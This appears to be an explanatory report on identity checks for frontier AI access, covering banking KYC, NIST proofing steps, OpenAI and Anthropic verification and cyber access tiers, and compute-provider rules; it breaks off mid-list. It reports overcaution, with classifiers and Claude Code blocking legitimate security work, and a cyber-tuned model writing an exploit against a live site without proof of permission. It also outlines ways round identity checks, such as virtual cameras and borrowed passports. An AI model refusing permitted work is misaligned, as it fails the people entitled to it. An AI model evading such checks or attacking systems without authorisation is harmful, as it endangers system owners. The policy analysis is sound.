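# Identity checks for access to frontier AI: privacy, verification and the evidence from online age checks

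## What does an identity check prove?

An identity check is a procedure by which a business establishes, to some level of confidence, that a customer is a particular real person or organisation. Banks have run such checks for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a provider to establish who its customers are and watch for suspicious use. In the 2020s researchers and governments began to extend the practice to companies that offer frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and to compute providers, which rent out the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run such models. They hope to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them, or at least to be able to trace those who do. But the checks also leave providers holding names, passport images and pictures of faces. Whether the benefits justify collecting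 this data depends first on what a check can establish.

### From bank accounts to AI models

*Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (Murphy, 2001) traces the American rules to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records and report cash transactions of more than $10,000. In 1988 the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, published *Prevention of criminal use of the banking system*, a statement of principles that encouraged managers to identify everyone who did business with their banks. From April 1996 US banks also had to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and one ground for suspicion was that a payment was out of character for the customer. To judge that, a bank needs some idea of what the customer normally does.

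In December 1998 four US regulators proposed to make banks build that picture through formal procedures, but they withdrew the plan three months later. One of the four, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had received 254,394 comments, most of them strongly opposed. The regulators' joint statement, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published, attributed most of the comments to concern about the privacy of the information that banks would hold. Murphy also records the dissent of Representative Ron Paul from a similar bill. Paul argued that bank employees could abuse the files and that hackers could get into them. But the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made anti-money-laundering programmes mandatory, and the Treasury later added customer due diligence to them, according to the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs*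 (2026).

Identification is a fairly small part of KYC, though it is the part most people have met. The Basel Committee's *Customer due diligence for banks* (2001) already went well beyond opening accounts, describing closer checks on riskier customers and active monitoring afterwards. Current American banking rules impose four duties, which are set out in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. A bank must verify who the customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank must also verify the identity of anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it and of one person who controls it. It must understand what the account is for so that it can draw up a risk profile. Finally, it must monitor the account, report suspicious transactions and update its information about the customer.

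The federal regulations in the eCFR require only that a bank's procedures let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. Banks can accept this standard because their later duties give them another chance to catch a launderer with a good false passport. He still has to move money, and the transactions may expose him.

Each of these parts has a counterpart in AI. Identification ties a name to an account. Risk assessment determines which models, or how much computing power, the account may use. Monitoring covers requests to a model or the size of a training run. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes that the US government have compute providers keep records and report high-risk customers above a set amount of computing power. A draft US rule of January 2024 was more detailed. According to Allison and Triolo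 (2024) in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, cloud companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, plus particulars of any large training run by a foreign customer. Allison and Triolo also point out that a cloud company can see that a customer is using a lot of computing power, but would have to take the customer's word for much of the rest, such as how the customer tests its models for safety.

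### The steps of identity proofing

Identity proofing ties an account to a real person, usually through a document check and a face match. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the best-known US guidelines for it. NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* divides the work into collecting enough evidence to single out one person, confirming that the evidence is genuine, confirming that it belongs to the applicant, and opening the account. On a phone, this usually takes five steps.

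The applicant starts by photographing a passport or driving licence. The app should take the picture live and refuse uploaded files, since live capture gives some assurance that a physical document exists. An attacker can get round this with a virtual camera, a program that feeds prepared images to the app as if they came from the lens. Generative AI has made these images easier to produce. According to NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, all types of remote proofing are in some way vulnerable to forged media, including video calls with a trained agent.

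Software then examines the document's format, security features and any signs of tampering, and the provider compares the details with the records of the issuing authority or another credible source. NIST lets automated document checks accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. Many products seem to struggle with this step, even though those limits sound lax. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, using identity documents from Maryland and California and forgeries that its investigators helped to supply. Five accepted more forgeries than the department's threshold allowed, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another rejected more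 than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forgeries.

The next step is a selfie with a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is seeing a living person rather than a photograph, a mask or a replayed video. NIST wants fewer than 7% of such attacks to succeed. The department also found wide variation among 18 products at this step. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six products that ask the user to do something, such as move, kept accepted attacks within the department's threshold, compared with one of the twelve that work from the image alone.

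The face match, which compares the selfie with the portrait on the document, is the most dependable of the automated steps. NIST's limits allow the software to wrongly match at most 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people and to miss at most 1 in 100 pairs of the same person. The Department of Homeland Security tested 16 systems, and ten met all its thresholds. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* gives the sample as 1,632 volunteers. Impostors who resemble the document's owner are a greater concern than the average impostor, because anyone who borrows a passport will try to borrow it from someone who looks like them. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that false matches in the median system were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar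 to the owner. Only seven of the 16 systems performed acceptably against such impostors.

Finally, the provider opens an account and binds an authenticator to it, such as a password or a security key. NIST also has the provider send a notice to a confirmed address, so that anyone who has been impersonated can object. After that, the provider normally checks the authenticator rather than the person's face.

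Most attackers have to defeat only one or two of these five steps. A forger who puts his own photograph on a false licence is a live person whose face matches the portrait, so only the document check and the record lookup can stop him. Someone who borrows a genuine passport will pass the document check but has to beat the face match. An accomplice who verifies under her own name and then hands over the login does not have to defeat any of the steps.

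Repeated attempts increase a forger's chance of passing. If a document check accepts one forgery in ten, and a forger makes five independent attempts unnoticed, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This is why NIST's guidelines also recommend watching for bursts of applications and repeated use of the same device.

### What a matched passport leaves open

If every step works perfectly, the provider knows that the rightful holder of a genuine passport was in front of a camera at the moment of enrolment, but not what that person intends. NIST's guidelines do not cover whether someone is suitable for a service or entitled to it. A passport also does not show who employs the holder, which matters if a company wants to open a biology model only to staff of recognised laboratories. It shows nationality but not current location, so enforcing a rule about users' location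 requires other evidence.

Even a perfect match between a selfie and a document does not show that the applicant is new. The same person may have opened an account last year under another name and lost it for misuse. To detect this, the provider has to search for the new face among all the faces it has on file. NIST permits such searches if no more than 1 in 1,000 wrongly produces a match, and it requires a human to review a match before anyone is refused because of it. With a million applicants, an error rate at that limit would wrongly flag about 1,000 people.

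An identity check also doesn't show who will use the account later. The holder can share the login, sell it or have it stolen, and an employee can pass a company's access to a friend. Only monitoring, or a fresh check at the time of use, can help detect this.

An identity check gives the provider a name. The provider can then ban that person, answer an investigator's questions, and perhaps deter people who would misbehave only if nobody could find them. The name is useful mostly after misuse has happened, and only for as long as somebody keeps the record.

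### Identity and attributes

Identity is who someone is, while an attribute is a fact about them, such as being over 18, being a citizen of a given country, working for a given university or not having been banned before. NIST calls a statement that gives such a fact without the data behind it a *derived attribute value*. Examples are "older than 18" instead of a date of birth, or residence in a district instead of an address.

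Many access rules depend on a single fact about the user. To enforce a minimum age, a provider only needs to know whether someone is old enough, not their name or even their birthday. A restriction on foreign users depends on citizenship or location, and eligibility for a research programme depends on affiliation. When a provider collects a full passport scan to check one of these facts, it does so mainly because a passport is the document people happen to have. Providers do need names to compare customers with a sanctions list, find the owners behind a shell company, or identify a suspect to the police.

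Attributes also go out of date at different speeds. Someone who is over 18 will stay over 18, but an employee can resign and a user can lose good standing at any time, so proof of employment or good standing needs an expiry date or a fresh lookup. Somebody also has to establish the attribute in the first place, often through the same passport check that the user hoped to avoid, but one body can do this once for many services. NIST describes signed packages of attributes, often held in a digital wallet on the user's device, which a service can validate without contacting the issuer.

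### Four designs

Providers have four basic ways to establish a fact about a user. In self-attestation, the user states the fact and nobody checks it. In inference, the provider guesses the fact, commonly the user's age, from behaviour and account data. Verified identity means that a named person or organisation has been confirmed against official documents or registers. An anonymous credential is a signed digital statement that lets its holder prove a fact without revealing a name. A later section explains the cryptography behind it.

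| Design | What the user reveals | To whom | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | A claim, such as a birth date or a purpose | The provider | What the user chose to claim |
| Inference from behaviour | No new document, but messages, habits and account history | The provider | A probable age or other trait, which may be wrong |
| Verified identity | Name, document image, usually a live picture of the face | The provider or a verification company working for it | A confirmed name, or only a pass, depending on the contract |
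| Anonymous credential | Identity evidence once; afterwards only the fact in question | The evidence to an issuer, the fact to the provider | That a trusted issuer vouches for the fact |

The rows do not rank the designs strictly by privacy. Inference spares the user a passport scan, but the provider has to observe people continually, and its guesses generally improve with more observation. Self-attestation is private because it requires no proof, which also makes it weak, though a false statement can give the provider grounds to close an account. If the holder of an anonymous credential misuses the service, the provider may have no name to give to anyone, whereas the bank model assumes that it will. Providers can also combine designs, for example by inferring everyone's age and asking for a document only where the guess is doubtful.

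### Counting the errors

False acceptance means letting through someone the check should refuse, and false rejection means refusing someone it should let through. The circumvention rate is the number of people who get past a check by any route, as a share of all those it should stop. This rate always needs a stated denominator.

Suppose 900 adults and 100 minors want to use a service for adults only. All the adults take a face-based age check, which wrongly refuses 45 of them, so its false rejection rate is 45/900, or 5%. Sixty of the minors also take the check, which admits 6 of them, so its false acceptance rate is 6/60, or 10%. The other 40 minors don't take the check; 25 of them get in through an older sibling's account and 15 give up. The circumvention rate among minors who wanted access is therefore (6 + 25)/100, or 31%, about three times the false acceptance rate that a vendor would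 quote. Those 31 minors make up 3.5% of the 886 people who got in.

Laboratory figures like those of the Homeland Security tests are false acceptance and false rejection rates. NIST's 10% ceiling for documents, for example, covers only fraudulent documents that went through the software, so it doesn't count a genuine passport used by someone else. A provider can usually lower false acceptance with a stricter threshold, but it will then turn away more legitimate users, some groups more than others. NIST therefore requires that face matching perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than it does overall, and it recommends trained staff who can help applicants without the usual documents, such as homeless people or disaster victims.

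### Why age checks are a useful comparison

Identity checks on AI services are new, and few outsiders can see how well they work. Online age checks have used the same methods (tick-boxes, guesses based on behaviour, documents with selfies and, recently, anonymous credentials) on tens of millions of people, many of whom strongly want to get round them. They have therefore produced evidence on evasion, leaks of identity data and public resistance that laboratory tests could not. The comparison is limited because age is a single attribute that changes predictably, and the typical evader is a teenager with a borrowed phone rather than a patient, well-funded hacking group backed by a state. The goals also differ, since an age rule that stops two minors in three may still achieve much of its purpose, while a rule meant to keep a dangerous model from one determined attacker fails if that attacker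 gets in once. Evasion rates from age checks are thus best read as a rough guide to what ordinary people manage with little effort, and a well-funded attacker should be expected to do better.

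## What do AI companies ask users to prove?

Most people who use OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude never show either company an identity document. The companies ask for proof mainly when a customer wants something they don't offer the general public, such as a new model or help with hacking tools, or when an account looks suspicious. They ask for more proof when the risk is higher. A developer may need only a passport and a selfie, while a team that tests the security of power grids has to pass a review that involves the US government.

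### One document, one account

OpenAI started with developers, introducing an identity check in April 2025 for "organisations", the accounts through which developers connect their own software to its models. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's developer forum, describes the first weeks. OpenAI sent developers to Persona, an identity-verification company, to photograph a government ID and take a selfie. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Unverified developers in the lower usage tiers could not use o3 or o4-mini, two reasoning models released in April, and no unverified account could use the new image model gpt-image-1.

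OpenAI said it required the check because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies. Many in the thread were unimpressed. Some did not want to give pictures of their faces to a vendor that might go bankrupt or lose them to hackers. One quoted an Oregon statute that lets businesses machine-read a driving licence for some identity checks but forbids them to store the data, so his complaint depends on what Persona reads from the photograph and keeps. A developer building a start-up alone wrote that he was looking for alternatives to OpenAI because he could not risk losing access without a reason. Others had no objection in principle but could not get the check to work. One failed because his licence photo was blurry, and the site kept giving him the same expired link. A complaint thread can't show how common such failures were. Some of these people had already paid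 for credits they could not spend on the new models.

OpenAI has since tightened the limit. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual can now verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to a block. Under the old rule, a friend could have verified about four organisations a year for other people. Now the friend can do this only once, and then can't verify an account of their own.

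OpenAI can require companies to complete a separate business verification. They supply their legal name, address, a description of what they do and, if OpenAI requests one, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these details with official registers and screen them for risk. Some products require this check, others the personal one, and others both. Advertisers need only the business check. If an applicant fails, OpenAI's staff can't overrule the result or explain it in detail, but the applicant keeps their existing access.

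### When Anthropic asks for a passport

Anthropic added ID checks to Claude in April 2026, also through Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce the company's usage policies and meet legal obligations. The user photographs a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic may ask for this when someone tries to use certain capabilities, as part of "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons.

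Anthropic's spokespeople have described narrower checks. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) quotes one as saying they were limited to a small number of cases in which activity pointed to fraud or abuse. In June, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, spokesman Michael Aciman said the checks applied to a small subset of accounts that Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave their owners a way to appeal. The Miami Herald pointed out that the company's written terms are broader than this. In practice, the checks also cover security researchers who apply for special access, even though nobody has flagged them.

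Aciman was responding to questions about a new privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the changes to consumer accounts and introduces a new category of information, "Verification Data". According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, this category covers an image of the ID, a photo or video of the face, a template of the face's geometry and the result of the check. PPC Land also quotes a technology lawyer, Tanya Chib, who objects that the policy treats a face scan as voluntary without explaining what happens to people who decline. She argues that under European data protection law, consent is valid only if people can refuse without negative consequences. Her objection seems strong where the check is a way to appeal, because someone who declines it presumably stays flagged.

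Some users disliked the choice of vendor, Persona, as much as the check. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that they were suspicious partly because Founders Fund, an investment firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

A few days after Anthropic published the policy, the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. The company had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models for everyone, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*.

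### Physical documents only

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts a digital ID, and neither company's help page gives a reason. OpenAI refuses mobile driving licences and digital ID cards, along with scans and screenshots, and Anthropic's list of unacceptable documents is much the same. Refusing screenshots makes sense because anyone can edit them, but a proper mobile licence carries the issuing authority's digital signature, which software can check directly. Software has to judge a photographed card largely by its appearance, and most products did this badly in the Homeland Security tests.

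A mobile licence can also prove one attribute without revealing the rest. People who hold one must still photograph the whole plastic card, including its number and often their home address. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assurance that it asks for the minimum information it needs.

### Guessing who is under 18

OpenAI instead infers the age of ChatGPT users. In January 2026 it began rolling out a model that estimates whether the owner of a consumer account is under 18. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and patterns of use over time. If the model classifies the user as a minor, or OpenAI has too little information to be confident, ChatGPT switches to a version with tighter limits on violent and sexual content, among other things. Adults misclassified as minors can lift the limits by giving Persona a selfie or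 an ID.

Most adults therefore never have to show a document. The burden falls on adults who use ChatGPT the way teenagers do or whose accounts are too new to judge. The fallback corrects only false rejections, because a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult has no reason to ask for a check and nobody will require one.

Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults, and its new policy allows it to ask for proof of age. PPC Land notes that the result Anthropic records can simply be whether the user meets the age threshold.

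### Why defenders volunteer for a check

Security researchers may want verification because both companies' safety classifiers cannot easily distinguish defenders from attackers. These classifiers are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers judged dangerous. A defender may need to test a repair with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, but an attacker needs the same code. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cyber work for this reason.

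Safeguards against cyber misuse sometimes block other work too. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German blogger and security researcher Sebastian van de Meer (2026) describes a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that was handed to a weaker model partway through because a classifier had labelled it as cyber work. He had not planned anything offensive. The classifiers scan everything the model reads, including files and search results, so he suspects that something he never typed may have set them off. He had also been blocked several times while tracing an ordinary operating system crash. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code refused to help its writer analyse a worm (a self-spreading malicious program) that searched victims' computers for Claude Code's own files, and referred him to Anthropic's verification scheme.

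Verification lifts only some blocks. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* distinguishes prohibited uses from "high-risk dual use". Prohibited uses, which include writing ransomware and stealing data on a large scale, remain blocked for everyone. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a flaw during a test, have a legitimate defensive purpose, and Anthropic will relax its classifiers on them for approved applicants.

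OpenAI launched its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes it as a framework based on identity and trust. Three months later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gave examples of what an approved user gets. The first request was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. For a user with trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The second request was to run the exploit against a named live website. GPT-5.5 refused even the trusted user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group of vetted defenders, wrote a program to do it.

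OpenAI trained that variant mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In such a case, an applicant gains help that the public model is already able to give, so someone who gets around the classifiers gains much the same help without showing a passport.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red levels

OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak and divides it into two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive tasks such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Daybreak Red adds advanced security testing and specialised cyber models. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which relaxes safeguards on older models, including GPT-6 Sol. On the newest and best general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI relaxes safeguards only for approved Red organisations, so individual researchers still face the standard ones.

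OpenAI requires individuals to secure their accounts before it checks an identity document such as a passport. According to an earlier version of its guide, users first need a paid plan and must turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and codes sent by text message or email. They must register at least two safer ways to sign in, including a physical security key, a small device that uses a stored secret to prove it is present at login. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet these conditions or lose access.

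The key must hold its secret in a form that nobody can copy to another device, and it must send OpenAI signed information about its model. These rules make it harder for anyone else to use the account after the identity check, because a physical key is harder to steal remotely than a password. They do little to stop an owner from lending the key. OpenAI may withdraw approval if a member removes the last qualifying key or turns the security setting off, and the member then has to verify their identity again.

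OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access after discovering a technical error in its own verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply under the current rules, but did not promise to approve them.

In May 2026 OpenAI let organisations state that their staff already signed in with a phishing-resistant method (one that a fake login page cannot capture) instead of enrolling each person in the account setting. The strictest conditions apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which needs its own approval on top of Red and accepts requests through OpenAI's programming interface only from internet addresses on OpenAI's list.

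### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic gave special access for security work through two schemes. Project Glasswing offered its Claude Mythos model to a group of organisations that secure the most critical software, while the Cyber Verification Program gave a single level of access to other models. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. The conditions below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and a red team is a group that does this by imitating a real adversary.

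| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
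| Evidence for Anthropic to examine | Photo ID, possibly a selfie; business details for an organisation; description of the work | The same, plus credentials of the testing team or firm | ID and business details, authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security measures the applicant attests | Multi-factor login; access keys for software replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, the same key replacement, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
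| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |
| Data retention | Required, unless the organisation has an exemption | Required, unless the organisation has an exemption | Required, unless the organisation has an exemption |
| US government's part | None stated | None stated | Works with Anthropic on the review of every application |

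On 15 December 2026, Anthropic will extend its requirement for phishing-resistant login to Defense Access and stop accepting long-lived access keys there. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify for the top tier, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to meet most such operators' needs. At every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things.

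### A bug hunter and a testing firm

An independent bug hunter, who looks for flaws in companies' products and reports them for a reward, needs a paid Claude plan to apply to Anthropic. She signs in to the company's verification portal, applies as an individual, photographs her passport and, if asked, takes a selfie. She then describes her work and accepts the terms. Links that a reviewer can open, such as a public profile on a bug-reward site, help her case, but a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Van de Meer, who applied shortly before the October changes, offered his blog and public profiles. If all goes well, she hears back in about two days and her access turns on automatically. If Anthropic turns her down, she can reapply after seven days.

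She gets Defense Access for herself alone. She can use it in reward programmes, within their rules, but not to test systems for a paying client. She may also be blocked from writing a full exploit, since that falls under Red Team Access. At OpenAI she would need a hardware key as well as the passport, and would get Daybreak Blue.

A penetration-testing firm can get more access but must provide more evidence. An administrator applies from a business account with the firm's registration number and their own ID. The firm also needs one credential in its own name. This can be full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, or accreditation from a body such as CREST. The right to assign numbers in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws, also counts, as does a recent credit there for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these credentials can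 instead show a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. While the firm waits for the Red Team decision, Anthropic gives it Defense Access if it qualifies for that.

The firm still can't start work for its clients. Anthropic's tiers cover only a customer's own systems by default, so to offer a service the firm must apply again, get a company officer's sign-off and wait about another week. Its clients may not use the model themselves and may receive only finished results that its staff have reviewed. OpenAI also bars members from passing Daybreak on to clients, though it lets them test other people's systems if they have explicit permission.

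The tiers do not fully separate individual applicants from firms. Someone who could not apply for Red Team Access under her own name could, on paper, meet the evidence rule for testing firms through a one-person company with a recent CVE credit. However, Anthropic warns that meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval.

### What the companies check and what they take on trust

These schemes check identity more thoroughly than anything else. Persona compares a face with a document, and the companies can look up a registration number, an accreditation or a CVE credit in a register that the applicant does not control. Software enforces a few other conditions. OpenAI's systems read the signed information from a hardware key. In Anthropic's developer console, a Defense workspace stays inactive if its access keys last longer than seven days. If a company there exceeds the seat limit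 of a higher tier, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Much of the rest is self-attestation. Companies state that they have run background checks, that staff work on company devices and that they limit outgoing traffic. Some evidence can be only partly checked. A redacted test report, for example, shows that a report exists, but a reviewer can't easily confirm the redacted parts.

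The most important fact that applicants attest to without proving is that they have permission to attack a particular system. In-house and government red teams confirm to Anthropic that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI's users agree to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. In OpenAI's example of the live website, GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead without requiring proof that the user had permission, although this was a simplified demonstration. OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, what they are targeting and whether the work is authorised, but an ID check establishes only who the user is.

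### Records after approval

Because their initial checks rely so heavily on trust, both companies want to monitor what users do afterwards. Many business customers used to have zero data retention, meaning the provider discarded their requests and the model's answers after processing. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended this as the default for its most capable models and began keeping the data for 30 days. It didn't change its consumer terms because it already stored those conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a skilled attacker can spread an operation over many sessions and accounts, each of which looks harmless alone. Anthropic also wants to notice when someone uses a company's stolen login.

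Banks and other regulated customers objected, and in September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic and send any warning to the customer's staff to investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the records. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

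This should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen login, since the customer wants to catch both. It offers less protection if the customer is a front for criminals, because the warning then goes to the people who caused it. The initial check on the organisation therefore matters more. Anthropic has kept a stricter default for its cyber programme, which lets its own staff review flagged activity. Organisations exempt from data retention may take part without storing data, but only for internal work.

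### Biology

Both companies run separate schemes for biology, and approval for cyber work does not relax the biological safeguards on Claude. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for legitimate researchers. That programme was for selected institutions that had service agreements with the company. The scheme described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* still admits only organisations. The applicant's identity, employer and authority to apply must be verifiable, and the research must fit the institution's mission. This last condition helps a reviewer test the applicant's stated purpose, because a purpose that is plausible from a vaccine laboratory would look odd from an advertising agency. OpenAI has a further application route for GPT-Rosalind, which gives access to its most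 capable models for biology.

The organisation again attests to its own safety measures inside the laboratory. It ticks boxes to say that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against rogue insiders and a named person who oversees access. It promises to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and it must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use of its access that breached the terms. A false answer is a material breach of contract. These terms give an honest institution good reason to supervise its staff, but they would not deter a group that expects to disappear before anyone sues.

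Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, was open only by invitation in early September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says researchers can now apply. For users outside the program, a classifier may send a biology question from the strongest public model to a weaker one. IntuitionLabs advises laboratories to record each switch, because changing models partway through a study can make the results hard to reproduce.

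## What do governments require of model and compute providers?

AI companies set up most of these checks voluntarily, while governments have concentrated on computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Few companies can rent out that many, so a government can monitor most of the trade by regulating a small number of firms.

### A bank's rules for renting chips

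From October 2022, US exporters needed a licence to ship the best AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a way to close this gap in 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they thought those customers would turn to other suppliers. They also pointed out that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones, which can't be recalled, because a compute provider can see how much each customer uses and cut off access at any time.

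Their scheme would apply only to projects above a threshold, measured in total arithmetic operations. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out this total without looking at a customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. That threshold would have covered only a handful of models at the time. The government would review it regularly, because better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power. Providers would keep a running total for each customer and start the checks before the customer crossed the threshold.

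Above the threshold, a provider would collect a company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number, and lists of its directors and board members. It would also collect the full name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of each key employee and beneficial owner. As in banking, beneficial owners are the people who own at least 25% of a company or control it. The provider would check all this against government registers, ask what the computing power was for and, where relevant, find out whether the customer was subletting it.

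The provider would then report to the government any customers who fit a "high-risk" profile. Some of the suggested warning signs are fairly strong, such as a place on a sanctions list, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more computing power than today's best models need. Others are weaker, such as a director's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern, which would also describe many harmless academics. The burden on those academics would depend on what officials do with the reports.

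A customer's purpose is the hardest for providers to check. Training a model and serving it to users both take a lot of computing power, and some providers sell "confidential" services that make it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of chip cluster and how its chips are connected, which the provider knows from the order. This might help a provider tell training from serving, but it would not distinguish a medical model from a military one.

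Customers might also split a large project into pieces that each stay under the threshold, as bank customers split up cash to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit. Providers could look for one customer behind several accounts and share information with each other, although antitrust law may limit this. Banking also suggests that such rules achieve little until regulators enforce them. Regulators barely enforced the cash-reporting rule from 1972 to 1985. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers.

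### The unfinished cloud rule

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report on their training runs. It based the identity checks on a presidential order from January 2021 about foreign hackers who rent American servers to launch attacks. It based the reports on President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the draft imposes no duties.

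Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the draft set no computing threshold for identity checks, so they would have covered even a foreigner renting one small server. Americans would have faced some checking too, because a provider has to establish which customers are American to identify the foreign ones.

### The rule on Chinese companies' remote use

A rule that does bind companies took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, published it as an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public comments on it. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

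The rule controls the chips in a data centre rather than the customer's login. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

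"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 H100s.

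This threshold limits the computing power available at a given moment, whereas Egan and Heim's limits the total a project uses. A developer that stayed just under it could still train a large model by taking longer. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need about two years to do that many. The limit would badly slow a company trying to keep up with the leaders, but it would not stop one willing to be a few years behind.

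This rule makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites, because it counts the combined computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance workloads as one system. A customer could still rent from several unconnected operators, but training a single model across them would be slow and awkward.

To comply, the operator of a data centre outside the United States has to establish:

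- where the customer has its headquarters;
- which company is its ultimate parent, and where that company has its headquarters;
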